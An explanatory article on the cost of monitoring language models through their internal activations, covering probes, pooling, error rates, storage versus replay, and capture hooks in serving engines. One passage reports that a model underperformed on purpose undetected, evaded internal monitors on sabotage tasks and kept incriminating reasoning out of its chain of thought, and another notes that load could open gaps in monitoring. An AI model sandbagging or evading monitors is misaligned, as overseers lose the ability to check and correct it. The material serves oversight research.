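# Reducing the cost of monitoring a language model's internal activations

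## What activation monitoring is and why its cost matters

Activation monitoring checks a language model by reading the numbers it computes internally, alongside or instead of its input and output text. For example, a developer who wants to catch requests for help with a cyberattack can train a small classifier, called a probe, on those numbers and run it while the model works. Google DeepMind has put probes that detect misuse into user-facing versions of its Gemini model, drawing on *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026).

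Probes are appealing largely because the model already computes its activations, so reading them on the same chip adds only a little arithmetic. Copying the activations off the chip, sending them over a network and storing them on disk requires much more data transfer and storage, so it becomes worth asking how much of each number needs to be kept.

### From tokens to activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each one. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer makes two additions to every token's vector. An attention step brings in information from other tokens, and in a model that writes from left to right these can only be earlier tokens. A feed-forward step then does further computation on that token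 alone. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule in one line:

h(layer ℓ) = h(layer ℓ−1) + attention update + feed-forward update

The residual stream is a running total for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the token's original vector plus the output of every layer so far. Here, an activation means the state of the residual stream for one token at one layer. Because of attention, an activation also reflects the token's context, so the activation for "shell" in a question about servers differs from the one in a question about beaches.

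The vector's length is the hidden width, d, which ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 80 layers and a width of 8,192, so each token produces 655,360 numbers in the residual stream alone. Monitors usually need far fewer. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) read a single layer of that model, the 31st, which they chose by repeatedly training on part of their data and testing on the rest.

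A monitor looks for a direction, meaning a weighted combination of all d numbers in the list. There is no particular reason to expect a single number, such as the 412th, to mean "harmful". Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream and adjust the model's weights to match without changing the model's behaviour.

### From an activation to a verdict

A linear probe computes exactly such a combination:

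s = w·x + b

Here x is the activation, w is a list of d weights, b is a constant and s is the score. The developer gets w and b by fitting them to examples with known labels, usually with logistic regression. Suppose the hidden width were only three, with x = (2.0, −1.0, 0.5), w = (0.5, −0.3, 0.8) and b = −0.9. Then

s = (0.5 × 2.0) + (−0.3 × −1.0) + (0.8 × 0.5) − 0.9 = 0.8

The developer also sets a threshold, and any token that scores above it is flagged. With a threshold of 0.5, a token that scores 0.8 is flagged and one that scores −0.3 is not. The margin is the distance between the score and the threshold, which is 0.3 for the first token and 0.8 for the second. It measures how far the score would have to move to change the verdict, not whether the verdict is correct.

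Many papers, including those of Kramár and McKenzie, use a sigmoid function to map the score into the range 0 to 1. The sigmoid never changes the order of two scores, so the verdict stays the same if the threshold is transformed too. For example, a score of 0.8 becomes 0.69 and a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.62. The units of the margin do change, so from here on "margin" refers to the raw score. Some probes also put a small neural network before the weighted sum.

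### One verdict for a whole exchange

A monitor scores each token in a conversation but must produce a single result for the whole conversation, so it has to pool the scores. For example, a four-token exchange might have scores of −0.3, 0.8, −1.0 and −0.7.

| Pooling rule | What it does | Score for the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Averages the scores | −0.30 |
| Maximum | Keeps the highest score | 0.80 |
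| Last token | Keeps the final score | −0.70 |
| Softmax-weighted | Averages, with weights that grow exponentially with the score | 0.22 |

At a threshold of 0.5 only the maximum raises a flag. (In practice a developer would fit a separate threshold for each rule.)

Attention pooling is also a weighted average, but the weights come from a second learned vector, so a token can have a large weight without a high score. McKenzie and colleagues show a request in which the word "jammer" scores high for danger, but most of the weight falls on "research" and "purposes", so the probe classifies the request as low-stakes.

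The rule for combining token scores can determine whether a monitor works at all. Kramár and colleagues hid cyberattack requests in prompts of up to about a million tokens, and a linear probe with mean pooling missed 99% of them, because a 50-token request in a 900,000-token prompt makes up only one part in 18,000 of the average. One of their maximum-based probes missed only 0.4%, but it flagged almost 8% of harmless long prompts, since a longer text gives more chances for some token to score high. Their selected design takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest. It missed 3% of the hidden requests and flagged about 1.2% of the harmless long prompts.

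Results on shorter texts are less consistent. When McKenzie and colleagues tried to detect "high-stakes" interactions, where the text suggests that significant harm could follow, mean, softmax and attention pooling did best, while the last token did consistently badly. But in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) found that an average of rescaled activations did much worse than the last token on their tasks. Learned weights don't guarantee an improvement either. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), attention pooling consistently did worse than a matched linear probe with mean pooling.

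Some of the disagreement probably comes from where the evidence appears in the text, and some comes from how the developer fitted the probe. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) applied directions fitted at the last token to every token and kept the maximum score, and accuracy fell in all six cases. The paper attributes the drop to the mismatch between how the directions were fitted and how they were applied, not to maximum pooling itself.

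### Counting the errors

Two rates describe a monitor at a given threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of harmful exchanges it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless ones it flags. Neither rate falls when the threshold is lowered, so choosing a threshold means trading missed harmful exchanges against false alarms. Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold by giving a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack.

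AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful exchange scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. A high AUROC can make a probe look better than it is at low false-positive rates. The probes of McKenzie and colleagues had an average AUROC above 0.91 across test datasets, yet at a false-positive rate of 1% the best of them caught only 43% of high-stakes cases.

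Even a 1% false positive rate is high when harm is rare. If 100 out of a million exchanges are harmful, a probe that catches 43% of harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would find 43 harmful exchanges and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in 200 would be correct. That may be tolerable if a flag only triggers a closer look, but it clearly isn't if a flag cuts off the user.

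A probe's threshold may not keep its intended error rate on new data. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) chose a threshold that should have given a mean-pooled probe a 5% false positive rate, but the rate on their test set was 19%.

### What a text monitor has to go on

The usual alternative to a probe is a second language model that reads the conversation and judges it. This takes much more compute, because the second model has to process all the text again, but it is more flexible. Tillman and Mossing note that one can prompt a model to look for something new without labelled examples, whereas a probe may need a substantial labelled set and detects only the property behind those labels.

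A text monitor has no access to anything the model computed but didn't write down. The best evidence that this matters comes from Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained a copy of a model to describe the original's activations in words, and used the method to audit Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions pointed to cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test, although its output never mentioned one. Nobody can check this directly, but the signs appeared more often in test transcripts than in real traffic, and less often after the team rewrote the tests to be more realistic. The descriptions also contain invented details, so they need corroboration.

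A probe that reads activations can still rely on superficial cues such as single words. The probe built by McKenzie and colleagues classified a message about fetching a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes, but no longer did so when they deleted the word "emergency". They leave open whether activations reveal safety problems that text can't, or only let a monitor reach the same answer with less compute. There is still a case for using both kinds of monitor, since *Activation Monitoring* found that the errors of probes and text classifiers were uncorrelated.

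Developers have relied heavily on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. In 2026 it is becoming less dependable, which gives them a more pressing reason to look at internals. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to put incriminating information there. In adversarial tests, Astra could underperform on purpose without detection, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and the company reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol overall. OpenAI still concludes that auditors need techniques that go beyond the chain of thought.

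### Reading in place and exporting

The overhead of monitoring activations depends mostly on whether they have to leave the accelerator (the GPU or similar chip that runs the model).

A service often doesn't need to store activations. If the developer knows in advance what to look for and has a probe ready, the probe can run alongside the model. For each token of Llama-3.3-70B, it multiplies the activation's 8,192 numbers by 8,192 weights and adds the results to get one score, after which the service can discard the activation. Pooling across tokens doesn't require storing activations either. A running total is enough for the mean and a running record for the maximum, and Kramár and colleagues give an efficient method for attention pooling. Since the service only has to keep a score, compressing the activation would save almost nothing.

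Exporting means copying the activations themselves somewhere else. The most common reason someone might need to do this is that the right probe doesn't exist yet. McKenzie and colleagues describe this as a practical weakness of their approach, because somebody must decide beforehand which concepts to monitor, and a risk that nobody thought of goes unmonitored. Stored activations would let an investigator train a new probe after an incident and run it over earlier traffic.

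The reader may also be too big to run where the activations are produced. Anthropic has trained "activation oracles", full language models that take activations as input and answer questions about them in plain English. They can be asked questions for which nobody has built a probe, but answering one takes more compute than producing the activation did. An outside auditor may have no access to the developer's chips and may therefore have to work with what the developer hands over.

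Even a probe that will later read activations in place must be trained on stored ones. Kramár and colleagues found that the activations from their long prompts did not fit in the accelerators' memory, and moving them in and out made training 22 times as expensive as training on short prompts.

How much an export has to contain depends on the pooling rule. For a linear probe, the average of the token scores equals the score of the average activation, so one averaged vector per exchange is enough for any mean-pooled linear probe that someone writes later. Maximum and attention pooling need the vector of every token. An alternative to exporting activations is replay, which means keeping only the text and running the model on it again when someone wants the activations. Guan and colleagues point out that replay saves storage but requires another forward pass. It also requires access to the model.

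Lossy compression therefore matters mainly for exporting. It replaces each activation x with an approximation x̂ that takes fewer bits, which shifts the score of a linear probe with weights w by w·(x̂ − x). Someone who already knows w can work out which errors in x̂ are harmless and allow many of them, but if the probe will only be built later, whoever compresses the activations has to choose what to discard without knowing w.

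## Working out the cost before building anything

A developer can estimate most of the cost of activation monitoring before building a monitor, using the model's dimensions and a few public prices. The probe adds some arithmetic to every exchange. If the activations leave the chip, each exchange also uses accelerator memory, network capacity and storage. The monitor may also delay the reply. Someone has to label examples and train the probe, and may have to do both again when the model changes.

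These costs differ by many orders of magnitude, so it helps to work through an example. The model in this example is dense (it uses all its parameters for every token) and has 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and a hidden width of 8,192, the same shape as Llama-3.3-70B. Each number takes 16 bits (two bytes), and an exchange is 2,000 tokens long.

| | Per token | Per exchange | Per million exchanges |
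|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own operations | 1.4 × 10^11 | 2.8 × 10^14 | 2.8 × 10^20 |
| Operations of an 8-billion-parameter text monitor | 1.6 × 10^10 | 3.2 × 10^13 | 3.2 × 10^19 |
| Operations of a linear probe | 16,384 | 3.3 × 10^7 | 3.3 × 10^13 |
| Size of one layer's activations | 16 KB | 32.8 MB | 32.8 TB |
| Size of all 80 layers' activations | 1.3 MB | 2.6 GB | 2.6 PB |
| Size of the text, uncompressed | about 4 bytes | 8 KB | 8 GB |

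### Arithmetic

A model does roughly two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. This count leaves out the comparisons between tokens in the attention step, which add about 2% at 2,000 tokens but would nearly double the total at 100,000. A linear probe does two operations for each of the 8,192 numbers in an activation, so it adds about one part in 8.5 million to the model's computation, while the text monitor adds 11%.

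Guan and colleagues use the same kind of estimate to compare probes with text monitors. They count only the marginal cost, meaning the extra operations that the monitor causes, and treat the activations as a free by-product of generation. For L tokens, a model of width H and a text monitor with P parameters, their formulas are:

| Monitor | Extra operations |
|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 2H |
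| Mean-pooled probe | LH + 2H |
| Rolling probe (highest average over any 16 tokens) | 2LH + 2L |
| Attention probe | 4LH + 5L |
| Text monitor | 2PL |

They applied these to Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, with interactions of about 442 tokens. The rolling probe needed 4.5 million operations. Qwen3Guard, a text monitor with 4 billion parameters, needed 3.4 trillion, or about 760,000 times as many. McKenzie and colleagues reported a similar saving, about six orders of magnitude.

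Ratios like these make the saving look larger than it is. Qwen3Guard's 3.4 trillion operations are only about 12% of what the 32-billion-parameter model uses on the same tokens, so replacing it with a probe that needed no computation would save at most that much. The saving in money is probably smaller still, because a text monitor processes many tokens in parallel while the main model generates its reply one token at a time, which uses the hardware less efficiently. The formulas also leave out memory, data transfer and the cost of making the probe.

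### Labels and retraining

Guan and colleagues trained each probe on 20,000 labelled responses, half of them unsafe, and used another 5,000 for validation. They took the labels from an existing public dataset. A developer who needs a new kind of label has to pay for it. Even at a hypothetical ten cents each, 20,000 labels would cost $2,000. Running the example model over 20,000 exchanges to collect the activations would cost about $15 at current rental prices.

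Part of this cost can recur with every new model. A probe is fitted to one model's activations, so a replacement model may need new labelled activations, a new choice of layer, and fresh fitting and validation. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* tests a way around this. It describes each activation by its angles to the activations of a few hundred reference texts, called anchors. A new model only has to process the same anchors, which need no labels, and the old probe can then be applied to the new model's activations when they are described in the same way.

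On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of the margin by which their AUROC exceeded 0.5, the score from guessing. A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 on its own model would fall to about 0.88 if it kept 85% of that margin. The loss varied a lot by task, and transfer sometimes failed even when a probe trained directly on the new model would have worked, so a developer would still want some labelled examples to check the result. The method also adds computation because it compares activations from all layers with every anchor. With 600 anchors, it would add about 0.6% to the example model's arithmetic per token, which is still far less than a text monitor needs.

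### Memory, transfer and delay

The weights of a linear probe take 16 KB of accelerator memory, while an 8-billion-parameter text monitor takes 16 GB. Holding activations can take much more memory than the probe. Serving software normally discards them almost at once, and *Understanding Activation Memory in Mixture of Experts Models* (Denneman, 2026) describes their memory use as small and steady when prompts are short. The KV cache takes more memory, because it holds intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute them.

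If a monitor keeps activations until the end of an exchange, one layer of the example takes 32.8 MB per exchange. A hundred simultaneous exchanges then take 3.3 GB, which an accelerator with 80 GB can probably spare. All 80 layers take 2.6 GB for a single exchange, about four times as much as its KV cache in Llama-3.3-70B. Denneman also points out that long prompts push activation memory to a peak before the model has written anything, and that AI agents can cause this repeatedly as they take in new context. An export buffer would compete for memory during those peaks.

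The next limit is how fast activations can be written to disk. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes collecting activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, at 14,000 tokens per second on a machine with eight GPUs. At that speed, the example model would produce 229 MB of activations per second from one layer and 18 GB per second from all of them. A fast disk that writes 1,000 MB per second could keep up with four layers.

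The price of moving data depends on where it goes. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, doesn't charge for moving data from its storage service, S3, to another AWS service in the same region. The examples on its *Amazon S3* pricing page use $0.02 per GB from Oregon to Virginia and $0.09 per GB out to the internet. At those rates, moving one layer's activations for a million exchanges would cost about $600 between regions and $2,700 over the internet, before any volume discount. Sending the text of those exchanges to an outside auditor would cost less than a dollar.

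Delay matters most when the service waits for the monitor's result before showing the reply. A probe on the chip finishes almost as soon as the activation is computed, while a text monitor has to read the exchange first. Exporting activations adds no delay if the copy runs in the background, but it can slow the whole service if the model has to wait for each copy.

### Storage

Researchers already store activations in bulk, mostly to train sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into features a person can interpret. Goodfire saved one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens, which took about 33 TB after compression, or 11 KB per token.

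Tilde Research's open-source tool *Activault* runs a model over a body of text, packs the activations and their tokens into large files, and uploads these to S3 or a similar service in the background. In one sample file from Llama-3.3-70B, 65,536 tokens take up about 1.07 GB. Large files reduce fees because storage services charge for each upload. At $0.005 per thousand uploads, the price in one of AWS's examples, uploading a separate file for every token in a million exchanges would cost $10,000 in upload fees, while using files of Activault's size would cost about 15 cents.

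Tilde Research claims that the tool cuts the cost of managing activations by a factor of four to eight. It also warns that large jobs can be slow and expensive, and advises users to keep the computers and the storage in the same region. When the developers tried much faster software for running the model, it saved no real time overall because upload speed was the bottleneck.

The monthly price depends on how quickly somebody needs the data. CloudZero, which sells software for tracking cloud costs, lists $0.023 per GB for S3 Standard, which returns files immediately, and $0.00099 for Glacier Deep Archive, which can take hours. One layer of a million exchanges costs about $700 a month on S3 Standard and $30 in the archive. Disks attached directly to a machine cost more. An earlier costing, *Training a sparse autoencoder in less than 30 minutes*, estimated about $1.71 per TB per day for stored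 snapshots, plus $11 a day for a fast disk to read from. At those rates, the same layer would cost about $2,000 a month.

### Storing activations or replaying the text

The alternative is replay, which needs only the text and the model's weights. Storing the text of a million exchanges costs about 17 cents a month, and storing the weights costs another $3.

A replay of one exchange takes 2.8 × 10^14 operations. The H100, a widely used Nvidia accelerator, has a theoretical peak of about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If replay reaches 40% of that peak, an exchange takes 0.7 seconds of GPU time. (The model's weights need 140 GB and an H100 has 80 GB, so two or more have to share the work, but the total GPU time stays about the same.)

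H100 rental prices vary widely. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median on-demand price of $3.92 an hour in November 2026. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*, which covers capacity booked in advance, listed $5.19 in most US regions before its October update. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives $5.97. At the median price, replaying a million exchanges costs about $770.

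The comparison then comes down to one formula:

break-even time in months = average re-reads per exchange × cost of one replay ÷ monthly cost of storage

Below this time storage is cheaper, and above it replay is. For the example:

| What is in storage | Monthly cost per million exchanges | Break-even if every exchange is re-read once | Break-even if 1% are re-read |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, S3 Standard | $700 | 33 days | 8 hours |
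| All 80 layers, S3 Standard | $56,000 | 10 hours | 6 minutes |
| One layer, Deep Archive | $30 | 26 months | 8 days |
| One averaged vector per exchange, S3 Standard | $0.35 | over 180 years | 22 months |

Storing one layer for about a month costs as much as one replay. If only 1% of exchanges are ever re-read, storage becomes more expensive than replay on the first day. Archive storage is also more expensive, because AWS charges for at least 180 days. That minimum comes to about $180, while replaying the 1% costs less than $8.

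These figures depend on some rough assumptions. Replay doesn't need an immediate answer, so it can use interruptible "spot" capacity, which Sarı finds is about 46% cheaper for the group of chips that includes the H100. It can also stop at the layer the probe reads. A probe on layer 31, like that of McKenzie and colleagues, needs only about 39% of the full computation. Together, the lower price and the shorter computation reduce the 33 days to about a week.

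Poor efficiency has the opposite effect. Kimi K2 Thinking uses only about 32 billion of its parameters for each token, so Goodfire's speed corresponds to about 11% of an H100's peak. At that efficiency, the example's break-even time would be almost four months.

The break-even time also depends on model size, because a replay costs much more with a bigger model, while storing the activations costs only somewhat more. An activation from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama takes 8 KB, half as much as in the example, while a replay takes about a ninth of the operations. The break-even time for that model is about eight days.

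Storing activations makes the most sense when a job reads them many times, as in training. Ten readings would raise the example's break-even time from one month to eleven. Even then, storing everything may be unnecessary. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) found that a sparse autoencoder could train several times on a smaller set of activations, which cut storage by at least a factor of eight in every configuration tested. Regenerating the activations on each pass would have saved the disk space but required as many model runs as using fresh text.

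Compressed storage has to cost less than replay as well as less than uncompressed storage. Suppose a developer stores one layer's activations on S3 Standard for a year. If every exchange is re-read once, compression has to shrink the activations by a factor of 11, to about 1.5 bits per value, to match the cost of replay. If 1% are re-read, the factor is about 1,100, which leaves 15 bytes for an activation of 8,192 numbers. Rounding each number more coarsely can't shrink the activations that much, since even one bit per value takes 1,024 bytes.

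There are two easier ways to save that much. The first is to store one averaged vector per exchange, which is 2,000 times smaller than the full set but only works with mean-pooled probes. The second is to store fewer exchanges. If a live probe can pick out the 1% that somebody is likely to re-read, storing only that 1% costs $7 a month, and the break-even time goes back to 33 days.

Besides the cost, replay requires access to the model and enough free accelerators at the right time. Replaying a million exchanges takes about 200 GPU-hours, so an investigator who wants the result within an hour needs 200 free H100s.

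### Replay through a different model

Guan and colleagues tested probes on one model's activations as it processed text written by another. They ran responses from two smaller models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and a version of Qwen3-4B that reasons before it answers, through Qwen2.5-32B and applied their probes to the larger model's activations. The table gives each monitor's AUROC on these responses and, for comparison, on Qwen2.5-32B's own responses.

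| Monitor | 32B model's own text | Text from the 1.5B model | Text from the 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-pooled probe | 0.982 | 0.844 | 0.784 |
| Last-token probe | 0.972 | 0.917 | 0.783 |
| Rolling probe | 0.971 | 0.962 | 0.887 |
| Attention probe | 0.965 | 0.935 | 0.722 |
| Fine-tuned 7B text monitor | 0.995 | 0.968 | 0.955 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 0.978 | 0.916 |

The text monitors also did worse on the smaller models' responses, so some of the drop probably comes from harder examples. The probes' performance dropped much more, except for the rolling probe on the 1.5B model's text. On the 4B model's text, every probe did worse than both text monitors, even though the probes' input included the model's hidden chain of thought and the text monitors received only the prompt and the reply.

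The probes came closer to matching Qwen3Guard when they had to flag a harmful response before it was complete. On the 4B model's text, the rolling probe caught 59% of harmful responses, compared with 60% for Qwen3Guard, and raised slightly fewer false alarms.

The cost comparison reverses, because each replay takes about 2.8 × 10^13 operations, roughly eight times what Qwen3Guard needs to read the text directly. A probe used this way is a text monitor that first runs the text through a 32-billion-parameter model, because the activations no longer come from the model being monitored and can't reveal what that model computed. Replaying the text through the model that wrote it avoids this problem, although numerical differences between runs can make the regenerated activations differ slightly from the originals.

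## Reading activations inside a running service

To monitor live traffic, a service has to capture activations while it generates replies for many users at once. The basic tool is a hook, a small piece of code that runs whenever the computation reaches a chosen point in the model. It can read, copy or change the activations there. The hook itself does very little computation. Most of the difficulty is that hooks can easily disrupt the speed optimizations in the serving engine, the software that runs the model. vLLM and SGLang are two widely used open-source engines.

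### How an engine processes requests

An engine handles each request in two phases. During prefill, the model processes the tokens of the prompt in parallel, which keeps the accelerator's arithmetic units busy. During decoding, it generates the reply one token at a time. Each decoding step involves little arithmetic, but the accelerator must read the model's weights from memory again, so memory speed limits decoding speed.

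Prefill produces activations much faster than decoding. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model from the cost example runs on four H100s, and activations leave through a link that carries 50 GB per second to the host (the ordinary computer that controls the accelerators). Rough estimates are:

| Step | Computation | Copying one layer | Copying all 80 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 8,192 tokens | 700 ms | 134 MB, 3 ms | 10.7 GB, 215 ms |
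| Decoding one token for each of 100 users | at least 10 ms | 1.6 MB, 0.03 ms | 131 MB, 3 ms |

Copying one layer's activations is a small load in both phases, but copying every layer's activations takes a quarter to a third as long as the computation, so it matters a lot whether the copy runs in the background.

Engines also mix requests together. With continuous batching, tokens from many users pass through the model in one long list, and new requests join as others finish. Goodfire built its capture system on SGLang and had to record each activation's request and position, then separate the list afterwards. SGLang also splits long prompts into chunks, so the activations for one document can arrive in several pieces.

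When a model is too big for one accelerator, the engine divides each layer among several, and partway through a layer each accelerator holds only part of the result. Goodfire's hook reads the residual stream just after the accelerators have combined their parts. Each accelerator then has the complete activation, so saving it from all eight would produce duplicates.

### Why a careless copy stalls generation

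The simplest hook is a few lines of Python that copy each activation to the host and wait for the copy to finish, which leaves the accelerator idle during the wait.

Such a hook can also slow down the computation itself. An engine normally records the operations in a step once, as a CUDA graph, and replays them so that the host doesn't have to launch each one separately. Python code can't run in the middle of a replay, so the engine has to go back to launching operations one at a time. This matters most in decoding, where each step is short.

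Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, measured both effects with Alibaba's small Qwen3-1.7B model on 64 prompts of 128 tokens. A built-in option in the Hugging Face library leaves the computation almost intact but makes it wait for each copy. It added 106% to prefill time and 11% to decoding time. Ordinary hooks in PyTorch, the framework most of these models are written in, have both problems and added 114% to prefill time and 117% to decoding time.

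Goodfire and Yu et al. avoid the wait in much the same way. Their hooks quickly copy each activation into a reserved buffer in the accelerator's memory, and the model keeps running. A separate thread on the host then collects the data using pinned memory, which the operating system keeps in a fixed place so that the accelerator can write to it directly. Other threads sort the activations by request and store them.

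### DMI-Lib and its overheads

In DMI-Lib, the system by Yu and colleagues, hooks are operations in the model's own graph, so the engine can record them with the model's other operations. Adding a hook takes two lines of code. The buffer is a ring, so new data overwrites old data that the host has already collected. The engine plans each step before running it, so the host can prepare labels for the activations in advance and attach them when the data arrives. If a model runs on several GPUs, each GPU has its own buffer, and the GPUs exchange no extra messages.

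The main tests used Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B. In batch jobs of 500 requests on one H100, DMI-Lib had much lower overheads than the other tools:

| What the tool captured | DMI-Lib | Other tools |
|---|---|---|
| One activation per layer, plus the model's final outputs | 1.0–3.3% | 20–57% |
| Seven points in every layer | 0.4–6.8% | 34–71% |

Exporting every layer's activations during live serving with vLLM increased the time per output token by about 6% on average under moderate load. For Llama-3.1-8B, for example, it rose from 7.0 ms to 7.3 ms. The increase stayed below 10% for all three models at up to 16 requests per second.

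These figures include moving activations to the host and storing them in an in-memory database, but not running a probe. In a separate test with Qwen3-4B, a run took 1.3% longer with the database in memory and 4.9% longer with it on disk than a run without a database.

The relative overhead should be lower for larger models, at least with the same number of hooks per layer, because a layer's computation grows roughly with the square of the hidden width, while the size of an activation grows linearly. Yu and colleagues didn't test a model with more than 14 billion parameters.

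### When the link is too slow

If hooks produce data faster than the link can carry it, the buffer fills. A larger buffer can absorb a short burst, but it will also fill if the overload continues.

DMI-Lib lets the operator reduce the load in two ways. Before a run starts, the operator can switch off some hooks, which removes their copying from the graph. During the run, the operator can choose between complete data and speed. Under the "completeness" policy, the model waits whenever the buffer needs emptying. Under the "best-effort" policy, DMI-Lib stops capturing some requests. It can drop the newest requests first, so that it finishes capturing those under way, or give priority to requests that match a pattern. Before each step, the host updates the list of requests to keep, and the copying operation uses this list, so the graph doesn't have to change.

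Yu and colleagues tested this under an extreme load, running only prefill with 325 hooks that also captured attention patterns, whose size grows with the square of the text's length. Capturing everything added 575–726% to the running time, not much better than the 807% for PyTorch hooks. Dropping some requests cut the overhead from 692% to 56% in one test. A small set of hooks stayed within the link's capacity and added 13–32%.

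Dropping requests is reasonable for research, where a sample is often enough. It is riskier for a safety monitor, because the gaps appear when the service is busiest, and an attacker might be able to cause them by creating extra load. Prioritizing requests that a check using less compute has flagged as suspicious would help, but the monitor would still miss some of the others.

### Choosing layers, tokens and a place to score

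Most probes need only one layer, and capturing one layer's activations can add almost no overhead. Gao (2026) timed a hook on one layer of Qwen2.5-7B in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, a paper mainly about setting alarm thresholds for AI agents. With one request at a time, the forward pass took about 26 ms and the hook added no measurable delay. With eight requests, the hook added 0.067%. The captured data took up 4–41 MiB, depending on the length of the text. These timings exclude the probe, and Gao doesn't name the accelerator. Eight requests is also a small batch for a busy service.

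Capturing more layers makes sense when nobody knows which layer a future probe will need, or when a classifier combines evidence from several. The overhead grows with every layer, so an operator who already has a working single-layer probe has little reason to capture the rest.

Which tokens to monitor depends on when the service needs the result. A probe on the last token of the prompt needs only one activation per request and can produce a result before the reply begins, but it can't detect anything in the reply itself. Scoring each new token during decoding lets the service stop a harmful reply partway through. When users send long documents, most of the activation data comes from prompt tokens, and a monitor that skips these tokens may miss an instruction hidden in the middle of a document.

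Besides avoiding the overhead of an export, scoring in place lets the service act within the same forward pass. *OrigaMI* (2026), which presents a serving system for tools of this kind, gives conditional steering as an example. One hook compares an activation at one layer with a stored vector. If they match, another hook adds a "refusal" vector at a later layer, which pushes the model towards declining the request. An exported activation would usually arrive too late for this, so exporting is better suited to later analysis.

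### Two plugins for vLLM

vLLM-Lens is a small open-source plugin that reads and changes the residual stream, so developers don't have to write the capture code themselves. Each request can specify its own combination of probes, steering and activation oracles, even when vLLM batches requests together. The plugin moves captured activations to the host's memory, compresses them losslessly and returns them with the reply. It also works when a model is spread over several machines. Its creators ran three lie-detection probes on 371 conversations with the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 in under four and a half minutes, using four machines with four H100s each.

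In their single-GPU test, vLLM-Lens was about 20% slower than vLLM alone. The test captured one layer's activations for every token of 1,000 replies from OPT-30B, an older Meta model. This overhead is much larger than Gao's, but it covers a whole job, including returning the activations.

IBM's plugin, as described in *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026), reads more kinds of data. It can capture activations as well as queries and keys, the vectors that the attention step uses to determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. It can also steer the model. A configuration file lists the layers and tokens to capture, and an "analyzer" turns the captured data into a result. One example scores the last token of an agent's prompt to estimate whether the agent's next action will follow a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output.

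The previous version of vLLM Hook delayed responses because it waited for every copy of the activations to finish and prevented the engine from using CUDA graphs. When Yu and colleagues used it to export every layer at just one request per second, users waited 152–252 ms for the first token, compared with 12–34 ms without it. Version 1, released in November 2026, lets the engine use CUDA graphs by default. Ko and colleagues describe the remaining slowdown in decoding as small but give no figure, and they still advise developers to use as few hooks as possible.

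### GateWatch: many classifiers at once

The operators of a service may want to watch for hundreds of things at once. *GATEWATCH* (Spanioli and David, 2026) describes a type of classifier that is designed for this and that people can read.

GateWatch starts from the features of a sparse autoencoder, such as a feature for promotional offers. The list of features is much longer than the activation, but only a few are active for any one token. For each feature it uses, GateWatch keeps one bit that records whether the feature's value is above a threshold, which is also a drastic form of compression. It then summarizes each feature over the text in one of three ways: whether it was active on the last token, on any token, or on at least two tokens.

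A rule combines these bits with logic gates such as AND, OR and NOT. For example, a spam rule could flag a message if an "offer" feature is active on any token and a "personal address" feature is not active on the last token. It would flag "Get your free prize" but not "Thanks, John".

To build a rule, GateWatch first keeps the summarized features that differ most between positive and negative examples. It then tries three methods of combining them. The first fits a logistic regression, rounds its weights, converts it into gates with chip-design software, and removes the gates that matter least. The second searches through possible formulas, and the third trains a network whose units gradually become gates. GateWatch keeps the rule that does best on validation data within a limit of, say, five gates. A five-gate rule has at most six inputs, so the service can store it as a 64-bit table, with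 one bit for each combination of inputs.

Spanioli and David tested GateWatch with Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight Google model with 42 layers, on 24 tasks, including detecting spam, toxic language and false answers. The GateWatch rows below are for five-gate rules from the search method, which did best on average.

| Classifier | Layers and tokens it reads | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on activations | Layer 20, last token | 83.76% |
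| Probe on all 16,000 features | Layer 20, last token | 81.66% |
| GateWatch | All layers and tokens | 80.49% |
| GateWatch | Layer 20, last token | 74.02% |

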